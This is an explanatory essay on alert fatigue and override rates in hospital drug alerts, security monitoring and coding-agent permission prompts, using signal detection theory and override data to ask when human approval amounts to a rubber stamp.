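# Alert Fatigue and Override Rates as Evidence on Rubber-Stamp Human Approval

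## Alerts, approvals and what counts as a rubber stamp

Alert fatigue occurs when people become less likely to respond appropriately to warnings because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Most of the research on it comes from hospitals, where a doctor orders a drug on a computer, a warning appears, and the doctor clicks past it in about a second, usually without harm. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter describes a harmful case at the University of California, San Francisco. A doctor ordered a common antibiotic for a young patient without realising that the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram rather than milligrams. An overdose warning appeared, and the doctor "clicked out of it". The pharmacist clicked out of a second warning, and the patient received 39 times the right dose.

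Wachter, a professor of medicine at the same hospital, reports that its doctors received 30,000 such alerts in one month and its pharmacists 160,000, which helps explain the two clicks. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, covers the same case (it gives the overdose as 38-fold) and reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". Though bad for this patient, the advice was good for most alerts, since the primer also holds that the vast majority are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases.

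Many safeguards depend on a person clicking to approve an action. When people approve nearly every time, it is hard to know whether they checked anything.

### The settings

The warnings in the San Francisco case came from clinical decision support, software that warns or advises clinicians while they prescribe or treat. It compares each order with a database of rules about doses, allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs the patient takes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, about one for every ten orders. Some alerts are active and block the screen until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason. Others, including those in Seoul, are passive lines of text beside the order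 that the doctor can ignore.

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when, say, an employee's account logs in from an unfamiliar country. An analyst checks the related records and then either passes the case on for a fuller investigation or closes the alert as a false alarm, which is the equivalent of the doctor's click.

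Programmers face the same choice in code review. A pull request is a proposed change to shared software. Before the change is added, another person reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. Until recently the author was nearly always a colleague, but now it is often a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for a user.

Coding agents have also introduced a much smaller unit of approval, the permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve a single action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked before it ran commands or modified files, so users clicked "approve" a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have instead sent each action to an automated classifier, and the user sees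 manual prompts again only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Prompts still matter as evidence because they have produced a very large record of people approving an agent's actions.

Signing off on automated research is at the other end of the scale from approving a permission prompt, which covers one command. In automated research, AI systems do most of the work and people direct, review or sign it. Anthropic's announcement mentions an early form at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, where research agents work overnight to improve evaluation scores and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. A signature on a night's research covers every choice the agents made, most of which the signer will never have seen.

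### Overriding a warning and approving a request

An override means going ahead with an action despite a computer warning, and the override rate is the share of warnings that people override. An approval rate is the share of permission requests that a person approves. Reports often quote the two rates side by side, and in both cases the easy response is to proceed. A 2007 AHRQ conference slide shows a drug warning that ends "press ok to continue prescribing". With a passive alert, the doctor does not have to press anything. One junior doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) took being able to dismiss an alert as a sign that it was not so important: "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" At a permission prompt, "approve" keeps the work moving, while a refusal leaves the user to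 work out what should happen instead.

Design can change this to some extent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product for building agents. The product has a plain confirmation step for simple cases. For harder ones, it hands control back to the person, who has to change the parameters or add context, rather than simply approve, before anything runs.

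Still, overriding an alert differs from approving a system's output. In an override, the software flags a person's order for a specific reason and the person proceeds anyway, perhaps because of something the software has no record of. In an approval, the person checks an item the system produced. Nothing marks the item as suspect, and the person may have less information about it than the system had.

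Trust in the machine therefore lowers the override rate but raises the approval rate, since a doctor who trusts the software too much heeds warnings that should be overridden, while a user who trusts an agent too much approves requests that should be refused. Newton and colleagues suggest that if AI makes alerts more accurate, busy doctors may start to accept them as automatically as they now dismiss them. So hospital findings do not apply to coding agents just because both percentages are high, though the effect of seeing the same box hundreds of times, mostly for no good reason, may carry over.

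Override rates also depend on how researchers define an override. Park and colleagues noticed that doctors often deleted an order after an alert and then entered it again, so they counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. They found an override rate of 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in an earlier study by the same group that relied on the computer log alone. Some of that gap has other causes, because in the later study the researchers deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override, and the hospital had switched to a different rule database. But they did find many "accepted" alerts that doctors had in effect overridden.

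### Four outcomes

Any check of this sort can end in four ways. The item is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either stops it or lets it pass. To fill in the four cells somebody has to find out which items really were faulty, and that is the expensive part. Park and colleagues did it for 382 alerts. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse went back to the patients' records and judged whether each alert had been relevant and whether the doctor had responded well. They sorted the results with a scheme from McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, which has its own names for the cells. If an order with a relevant alert counts as faulty and an order with an irrelevant alert as sound, the result looks like this:

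| | Faulty order | Sound order |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor changes it | 13 (success) | 8 (unintended adverse consequence) |
| Doctor goes ahead | 15 (non-adherence) | 340 (justifiable override) |

The table leaves out six cases, all with irrelevant alerts, in which the panel could not judge the doctor's response.

Four measures follow from the cells.

- The base rate is the share of all items reaching the reviewer that are faulty or dangerous. In Seoul it was 28 of 382, or 7.3%.
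- The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops: 13 of 28, about 46%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops: 8 of 348, about 2%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that point to a real problem, again 28 of 382.

Only orders with a warning count as items here, so the base rate equals the positive predictive value, and the table omits faulty orders that set off no warning. If a doctor looks twice only when the software prompts it, the quality of the warnings determines how often a second look finds a problem. A user at a permission prompt has no such filter, so the base rate there depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous, which is presumably rare.

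An approval rate depends on the reviewer's detection rate and false rejection rate, and on the base rate in the cases the reviewer receives. This makes it hard to interpret on its own.

The Seoul numbers warrant some caution. They come from twenty often-overridden warnings, with drug-interaction alerts excluded, and the detection rate is based on 28 cases. The panel members agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were right.

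### Defining the rubber stamp by behaviour

Regulators already use the phrase "rubber stamp", and they tend to define it by what the person was able to do and whether they thought about the decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), asks whether a human has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision, or just applies the output of an automated system "without meaningful consideration". Its example is a hiring manager whose software sorts applicants into red, amber and green. The manager reads the green applications, glances at the red ones and rejects them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on each one. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) puts more emphasis on results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective when it has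 a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and contrasts meaningful involvement with a "symbolic gesture".

It is very hard to observe whether a person gave something real consideration, and the person may not know either. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, one of whom described the routine of checking the kind of alert and cancelling it as "so mindless". Yet many of the doctors who worked this way felt they recognised the alerts quickly and correctly, and did not consider themselves fatigued. A fast dismissal can come from fatigue or skill, and a slow one from careful thought or a badly worded alert.

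Rubber-stamping is easier to define by behaviour. A reviewer is rubber-stamping when they are about as likely to approve a faulty item as a sound one. Their detection rate is then about equal to their false rejection rate, so their approval gives almost no information about whether an item is sound.

This definition doesn't depend on the reviewer's motive. A rubber stamp can be a bored reviewer, a diligent one who reads every line but lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong, or a junior who has no real say. One of Newton's interviewees explained clicking through alerts by saying, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". The ICO's hiring manager might not count as a rubber stamp if a glance at the red applications were somehow enough to pick out the ones that the software had misjudged, though the law could still object to how the manager worked.

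A reviewer can also be a rubber stamp without a high approval rate. One who decided by tossing a coin would approve only about half of the items and would still be a rubber stamp. The Seoul doctors, by contrast, went ahead with about 98% of the sound orders and about 54% of the faulty ones. Theirs was an imperfect and arguably bad check, but it wasn't a rubber stamp, because it distinguished between the two.

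Psychologists have a standard way to keep these things separate, signal detection theory, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who oversee AI. It distinguishes sensitivity, meaning how well somebody can detect errors, from response bias, meaning how readily they report one given the same evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same pair of measures for overseers that are themselves language models, with the usual symbols d′ for sensitivity and c for bias. The textbook formula is

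d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A rubber stamp has a d′ near zero, whatever its bias. The Seoul counts give a d′ of about 1.9, together with a strong bias towards letting things through.

Rubber-stamping, as defined here, is a matter of degree, because "about as likely" has no exact cutoff. It also depends on the kind of fault. A code reviewer who catches nearly every clumsy line but misses nearly every security hole is a real check on style and a rubber stamp on security. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points to one reason for such a difference: an overseer can pick up only cues that are accessible and arrive in time.

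Alert fatigue is a narrower idea than rubber-stamping, because it is a decline with a particular cause, whereas someone can rubber-stamp from the first day. Measurements of it are also hard to find. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, which requires someone to establish which responses were appropriate.

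The evidence therefore has to show whether approvers stop faulty items more often than sound ones, and by how much. Arithmetic can show which approval rates are compatible with careful work. System records count the clicks, experts can re-examine old cases to judge whether the clicks were right, and interviews add what people believe they were doing. Some trials change the number or form of the alerts and measure how people respond. The most direct method is to use items with faults the experimenter already knows about. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting such errors in the output of AI agents to see whether the user catches them.

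## What an approval rate can and cannot show

In an invented example, a coding agent sends 100 faulty requests and 9,900 sound ones to each of two reviewers, Ann and Bob. Both wrongly reject 2% of the sound requests, but Ann catches 90% of the faulty ones and Bob catches 14%.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests stopped | 90 | 14 |
| Faulty requests approved | 10 | 86 |
| Sound requests wrongly rejected | 198 | 198 |
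| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.9% |

Bob lets through more than eight times as many faults as Ann, yet his approval rate is less than one percentage point higher. The reason is easier to see in a formula. If D is the detection rate, F the false rejection rate and p the base rate, then

approval rate = 1 − F − p(D − F)

A real check differs from a rubber stamp in D − F, but the formula multiplies that difference by p. When p is 1%, replacing a rubber stamp with a reviewer who catches every fault changes the approval rate by only about one point. A one-point increase in F lowers it by almost as much. If Ann still caught 90% of the faults but wrongly rejected only 1% of sound requests, she would approve 98.1% of all requests, which is more than Bob does.

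If the base rate of faults is known, an approval rate sets an upper limit on the detection rate. A reviewer who approves 99.8% of 10,000 requests has rejected 20 of them. If 100 were faulty, this reviewer caught at most 20% of the faults, even if every rejection was right. The limit is below 100% only when the approval rate is higher than the share of sound requests, which is 99% here. Ann and Bob both have approval rates below 99%, so those rates alone can't rule out that either of them caught every fault.

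Overall accuracy is no better a measure. Someone who approved all 10,000 requests unread would be right 99% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Ann. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, advise researchers to avoid accuracy where they can, because it combines ability with bias and counts a harmful miss the same as a needless rejection.

### Why a perfect doctor would override most alerts

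Drug-warning software sorts the orders before the doctor responds, which adds a step to the arithmetic. In another invented example, 50 of 10,000 drug orders (0.5%) are harmful. The software flags 90% of the harmful orders and 10% of the safe ones, producing 45 correct alerts and 995 false ones. Only 4.3% of the 1,040 alerts are correct, so a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override about 96% of them.

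A more sensitive alert would barely change this. If it caught all 50 harmful orders, 4.8% of alerts would be right. If the original alert fired on 1% of safe orders instead of 10%, 31% of alerts would be right, and the perfect doctor's override rate would fall to 69%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same point about intrusion detection software: when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits its performance. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and normal traffic. About 92% of its alarms are false.

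The Seoul emergency department comes close to the invented case. Of the 376 alerts for which the expert panel could judge the response, 348 were irrelevant, so a perfect doctor would have gone ahead with the order 92.6% of the time. The real doctors did so 94.4% of the time, which is nearly the same rate, even though they missed 15 of the 28 orders that needed changing.

So a high override rate is mainly evidence about the alerts, but it doesn't follow that people should ignore them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy for deciding how to respond to signals. Doctors can do something similar by weighing an alert against what they know about the patient, but only if they look at it.

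### How much evidence a rejection needs

Faults don't come labelled. A reviewer has to decide how suspicious an item must look before rejecting it, and signal detection theory has a rule for where to draw the line. Reject the item when

P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss]

The left-hand side is called the likelihood ratio. If a command to delete a backup appears in faulty requests 50 times as often as in sound ones, the ratio for that command is 50. On the right, p is the base rate, so (1 − p)/p is the number of sound items for each faulty one. The cost of a false rejection is how much worse it is to stop a sound item than to approve it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to approve a faulty item than to stop it.

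The rule comes from choosing the threshold that gives the highest total payoff across the four possible outcomes, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain this with someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the two mistakes are equally bad. The threshold is then 1, and the person should drive whenever the sky looks more like a wet day's than a dry day's. If it rained on only one day in a hundred, the threshold would be 99, and the person should cycle even under some fairly dark clouds.

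The table gives the threshold for decreasing base rates, first with both errors weighted equally and then with a miss weighted 100 times as heavily as a false rejection. The last two columns show the results for a reviewer who uses the second threshold and has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, slightly above the Seoul doctors' 1.9. These results are based on the usual textbook assumption of two normal curves with the same spread.

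| Base rate | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, miss 100 times as costly | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer's ability is the same in every row. When the base rate of faults falls from 1% to 0.01%, their detection rate drops from 84% to 10% because they respond correctly to faults being rarer. By the behavioural definition they are then close to a rubber stamp, although they have not become tired or lazy.

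Reviewers who are worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones should be even more inclined to approve. With a d′ of 1 and a base rate of 0.1%, the best available policy catches under 4% of faults. In an experiment that Lynn and Barrett reanalysed, 75 people judged whether faces were angry when angry faces were uncommon. Those who were worse at telling the faces apart were also more reluctant to call a face angry, as the theory predicts, and people whose reluctance was closer to the ideal for their ability earned more points. Approving almost everything can therefore be sensible for a reviewer who can't tell which cases are faulty. Clearer evidence would help such a reviewer more than being told to be careful, which would mostly produce more false rejections.

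*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold, demanding much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. This is the low-prevalence effect, and in some experiments it raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

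The effect might be smaller, or at least different, for people approving requests. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and few of the experiments used base rates under 1%. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and someone who approves an agent's commands seldom learns that. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift is reversed, and people call more things targets as targets become rarer.

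Research that Lynn and Barrett cite suggests that people also adjust to base rates more easily than to the consequences of mistakes. This is worrying for approvals because a reviewer will probably notice that almost nothing is wrong, but may not allow enough for how bad it would be if something were.

### When careful reading pays

The threshold rule takes the evidence as given, but getting evidence takes time. Careful reading is worth its cost only if

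p × ΔD × L > c

where ΔD is the gain in the detection rate from reading carefully instead of glancing, L is the loss averted for each extra fault stopped, and c is the cost of the extra reading. Suppose careful reading takes two more minutes per item and raises detection from 20% to 80%, and that each fault that gets through takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. These numbers are invented too.

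- At p = 0.1%, reading saves 0.001 × 0.6 × 600 = 0.36 minutes per item on average, about 22 seconds. It costs two minutes, so it isn't worth doing.
- At p = 1%, it saves 3.6 minutes per item and is worth doing.

The break-even base rate is about 0.56%. At 0.1%, careful reading would be worthwhile only if a fault did more harm than the loss of about 56 hours. A fault that could kill a patient or wipe a company's database easily exceeds that threshold, so the rarity of faults doesn't by itself justify only a glance.

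Several recent papers on AI systems contain versions of this rule. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives nearly the same inequality for chains of AI agents, with an extra term for an agent's own mistakes, which checking its input cannot remove. In the simplest case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is best to review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise to review none. Partial review can be best if one unreviewed error can lead to others. In the book's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the recommended share to review is about a fifth. The book presents this as a conceptual model and hasn't estimated it from data.

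Whether careful reading is worthwhile depends on whose loss L is, which is why *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs. If the reviewer in the example above bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, careful reading at p = 1% saves them 22 seconds on average but takes two minutes, so a self-interested reviewer will glance instead. To the institution, this looks like carelessness. The same paper notes that deeper checking takes more effort, because reviewers find obvious errors first and finding later ones may require redoing a calculation or consulting an expert.

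In the model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026), the reviewer chooses how long to read. If the draft has a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. If κ is 5 minutes, repairing a caught fault takes 10 minutes, and a missed fault leads to 600 minutes of lost time, checking isn't worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. Just above that rate, only a short check is worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, the best reading time is about 50 seconds, which catches about 15% of the faults.

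With these costs, Bob's 14% detection rate would be close to the best use of his time, while Ann would be wasting time by catching 90%. Bob's record doesn't include these costs, so it can't show on its own whether he is a bad reviewer.

The model also implies that, above the break-even point, a reviewer who knows the error rate lets faults through at the same 0.85% however good the AI is, because they read less as it improves. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, improving it therefore only makes the work faster. This result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly, or not at all, under other assumptions.

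Reviewers who underestimate the error rate do worse. If Lijo's reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, and the true value is well above break-even, they save about 12 minutes of review time per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra faults. In his test, an AI reviewer that was told the error rate was a tenth of its true value checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it passed no wrong figures. The test involved one AI model and no people. Justifying an end to checking also takes a long time, because someone would have to check 352 drafts in full and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

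### Volume and the seconds available

So far we have assumed that reviewers have as much time as they want, but they usually don't. Suppose a reviewer spends an eight-hour shift on approvals, 1% of items are faulty, and Lijo's detection curve holds with κ at 5 minutes.

| Items per shift | Time for each | Detection rate | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 min 48 s | 62% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
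| 1,000 | 29 s | 9% | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 3 s | 1% | 1.0 | 99 |

A reviewer given a hundred times as many items catches well under twice as many faults and misses about 260 times as many. The curve probably overstates how many faults reviewers catch at the shortest review times, since three seconds may not be enough to work out what a request is. Hardly any doctor or programmer can spend a whole shift on approvals, either.

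The calculation assumes that a minute of reading is as effective at the end of the day as at the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. A guard program decides which of 125 agent actions to send to the reviewer and which to allow automatically. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe. When the guard sends every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when it sends 64% of actions.

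Turan says this follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, which he didn't fit to data from real people. The high failure rates also reflect a deliberately hard set of actions and a weak guard. But the argument requires only that reviewing one item leaves the reviewer less able to review the next, and that the guard can identify harmless items fairly well.

### Why people approve by reflex

A reviewer might have any of several reasons for clicking without looking, and the approval rate does not show which one applies.

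In learned discounting, which psychologists also call the cry wolf effect, people respond less to a warning because it has usually been wrong. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to fail-safe design, in which engineers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. The evidence isn't uniform. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether reliability was high or low, and the paper cites other simulator studies in which compliance changed little as false alarms varied.

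Shortage of attention is a different problem, because it can happen even when every warning is good. The reviewer may have too many items for the time available, or may be tired by the later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists too little viewing time among the things that stop an overseer from noticing a cue.

Habituation is a decline in response to something because it keeps recurring. The hundredth identical alert gets less of a reaction than the first, even if the alerts have been accurate. This is easy to confuse with learning to discount an unreliable alert, since most alerts that recur a hundred times are also mostly wrong. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm* reports a field experiment that separated the two. Wild Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls in a row, either with a snake present or without one. Without a snake, the time they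 spent vigilant fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth. With a snake, it went from 72% to 56%, a difference too small to count as a decline. So eight repetitions weren't enough to stop the birds responding when there was a real threat. However, the snake itself may have kept them alert, and eight calls is far fewer than the number of alerts a doctor sees in a month.

People may also approve because they rely on another check. A doctor may expect the pharmacist to catch a bad dose, and a programmer may expect the automated tests to catch a bad change. A reviewer may even rely on the AI system itself, assuming that it wouldn't have proposed anything dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who over-trust automated output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, and distinguishes this from the fatigue caused by repeated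 approval requests. It adds that such reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to disagree.

These explanations make different predictions about the detection rate:

| Explanation | More items, same base rate | More faults, same number of items | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned discounting | No change | Rises, once people notice | No change if the warnings prove right |
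| Shortage of attention | Falls | Little change, unless people find more time | No change if the workload is the same |
| Habituation | Falls if the extra items look alike | Little change | Falls; a new design helps for a while |
| Reliance on another check | Little change | Little change, until the other check visibly fails | No change |

The way to test whether reviewers rely on another check is to remove it, or tell them it no longer exists, and see whether they start catching more problems.

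Workplaces seldom change just one of these things at a time. When a hospital switches on a poor new rule, its doctors get more alerts, a smaller share of them are right, and the same text appears repeatedly. Any of the first three explanations would predict how the doctors respond. Reviewers may also have all four problems at once. It still matters which one dominates, because halving the number of prompts helps a reviewer who is short of attention a lot, but doesn't help one who assumes that the tests will catch any mistake.

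### Measures that would show rubber-stamping

The most direct measure is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. Ann scores 88 percentage points and Bob scores 12, although their approval rates differed by less than one point. The Seoul doctors score about 44.

The difference is useful for diagnosis but makes a poor target. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives the best threshold separately for accuracy, for reward and for this difference, which is maximised at a threshold of 1 whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tried to maximise it would catch about eight faults in 10,000 items instead of four, but wrongly reject nearly 1,600 sound items instead of about 160. That may or may not be worthwhile. Reporting d′ alongside the difference helps show whether a low score comes from poor ability or from a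 high threshold.

The misses are all among the approved items. An auditor who re-examined 1,000 of Ann's approvals would expect to find one fault, against nine in 1,000 of Bob's. With a base rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need samples about ten times as large to see the same contrast. Planting errors takes much less work, since 20 or 30 of them would easily distinguish Ann from Bob. But planting errors makes faults more common, and people look harder when faults are more common, so the detection rate for planted errors may be higher than the reviewer's usual rate. It also helps to know why the reviewer rejected an item. *Beyond Accuracy*, which tests language models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the rejection names the rule that the item broke, since a generally suspicious overseer will stop some faulty items by accident.

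A second measure is how the score changes with the volume of requests. If a reviewer scores 60 points on days with 50 requests and 15 on days with 500, they can do the job but have too many requests. If they score 12 on both, fewer requests won't help, and the problem is more likely to be a lack of knowledge or authority, or reliance on some other check. The comparison must use the same kinds of requests on quiet and busy days. Ray and colleagues propose a similar measure of alert fatigue.

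Time spent per item is the easiest thing to record. On its own it can't separate skill from fatigue, though a three-second approval of a 400-line change does show that the reviewer didn't read the change. Time is more useful alongside the detection rate, because a reviewer who gets faster and still catches as much has probably become more skilled. It also helps to check whether time varies with the stakes. Someone who spends three seconds on a request to list the files in a folder and three seconds on a request to delete them is probably not reading either.

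## How often drug alerts are overridden

Prescribing software records most of the clicks that doctors make, so hospitals have a large amount of data on overridden alerts. The data show how many alerts appeared, how many were overridden, and sometimes how long each one stayed open. They don't show which orders were faulty, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them alone. But they can show whether doctors respond differently when alerts are more numerous or more repetitive, as the idea of alert fatigue predicts.

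### What the software records

A drug-interaction alert appears when a newly ordered drug and one of the patient's other medicines form a pair on a stored list. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at two hospitals in Riyadh. Some of its rules came with the software, and the hospitals' pharmacists adapted others. Every alert was a "soft stop", which let the doctor cancel the order, change it or go ahead. Doctors who went ahead had to choose a reason from a menu, and then saw a box for free text.

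The reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts explain very little. In 38% of the overrides the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. About two-thirds of the 13,461 free-text entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

American records have similar problems. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected a year of interaction alerts from ten healthcare organisations, which offered doctors between 3 and 100 override reasons. Seven of the ten included reasons that make no sense for an interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and doctors chose these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times. Some doctors were probably clicking whatever came first. They may still have read the alert,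 since a doctor who reads it and disagrees may not care which reason they choose.

Doctors most often justified an override by promising to monitor the patient or take precautions, which accounted for 40% of the overrides with a recorded reason. Only one organisation let doctors order the monitoring from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. Elsewhere the doctor had to place a separate order, and the override log doesn't show whether that happened.

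### The pooled rates

The most quoted range for override rates, 49% to 96%, comes from a review of 17 papers in a chapter of van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Only nine of those papers gave override rates. Van der Sijs led the introduction of prescribing software at a Rotterdam hospital and began the research after doctors there admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

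Two newer reviews average override rates across studies of drug interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, included 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

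The two intervals barely overlap, and neither shows the likely rate at a particular hospital, because a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. The individual studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and some hospitals fall outside that range. Doctors in Riyadh, for example, overrode 97.3% of interaction alerts. Felisberto and colleagues report an I² of 100%, which means practically all the variation between their studies came from real differences rather than chance. A very high I² is expected when each study has thousands of alerts, because chance variation is then tiny. The average therefore depends a lot on which hospitals happened to publish.

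Large sites can also dominate a combined override rate. Doctors at the ten organisations studied by Wright and colleagues overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts, but one organisation supplied nearly half of those alerts. The organisations' individual rates ranged from 65% to 95%, with an unweighted average of 87%.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation comes from how serious the alerts are. Van der Sijs gives these override rates from a teaching hospital in Birmingham that sorted its alerts into two levels:

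| Type of alert | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 85% | 93% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 73% | 85% |
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |

A hospital that shows only serious alerts should have a lower override rate than one that shows everything, even if its doctors are no more careful. The difference may be modest for drug interaction alerts. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of all such alerts and 87% of the high-priority ones.

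The mix of alert types also affects the override rate. Almost 80% of the 4.4 million alerts in Riyadh warned that a patient was already getting the same drug. Some of these came from ordinary prescribing. A doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat the tablets as duplicates. Doctors overrode 94.7% of the duplicate alerts and 95.2% of all alerts. If the hospitals had switched off every duplicate alert and doctors had responded to the rest as before, there would have been almost 80% fewer alerts. But the override rate would have risen to 96.9%, so a hospital that judged the change by that rate would conclude that it had made things worse.

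Setting also affects override rates, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the alerts themselves. The Riyadh doctors saw more than three alerts per medicine ordered for inpatients and about 0.4 per medicine ordered for outpatients. They overrode 93.6% of the inpatient alerts and 97.8% of the outpatient ones, so the override rate was lower where alerts were much more frequent.

Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. Park's Seoul study, described earlier, found that a log can undercount overrides when doctors delete an order and enter it again. Logs can also overcount them. In Wright and colleagues' data, doctors overrode nearly 12,000 alerts while stating that they agreed with them, for example because they meant to stop the other drug in the pair. About 52,000 more overrides came from people who weren't ordering a medicine, some of whom were entering a drug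 from the patient's history. Together these are only about 3% of the overrides with a recorded reason, and some doctors may have picked those reasons at random. How a study groups its alerts can have a larger effect. One Montreal study in van der Sijs's review had an override rate of 35% for interactions, apparently because it counted some interactions in a separate toxicity category.

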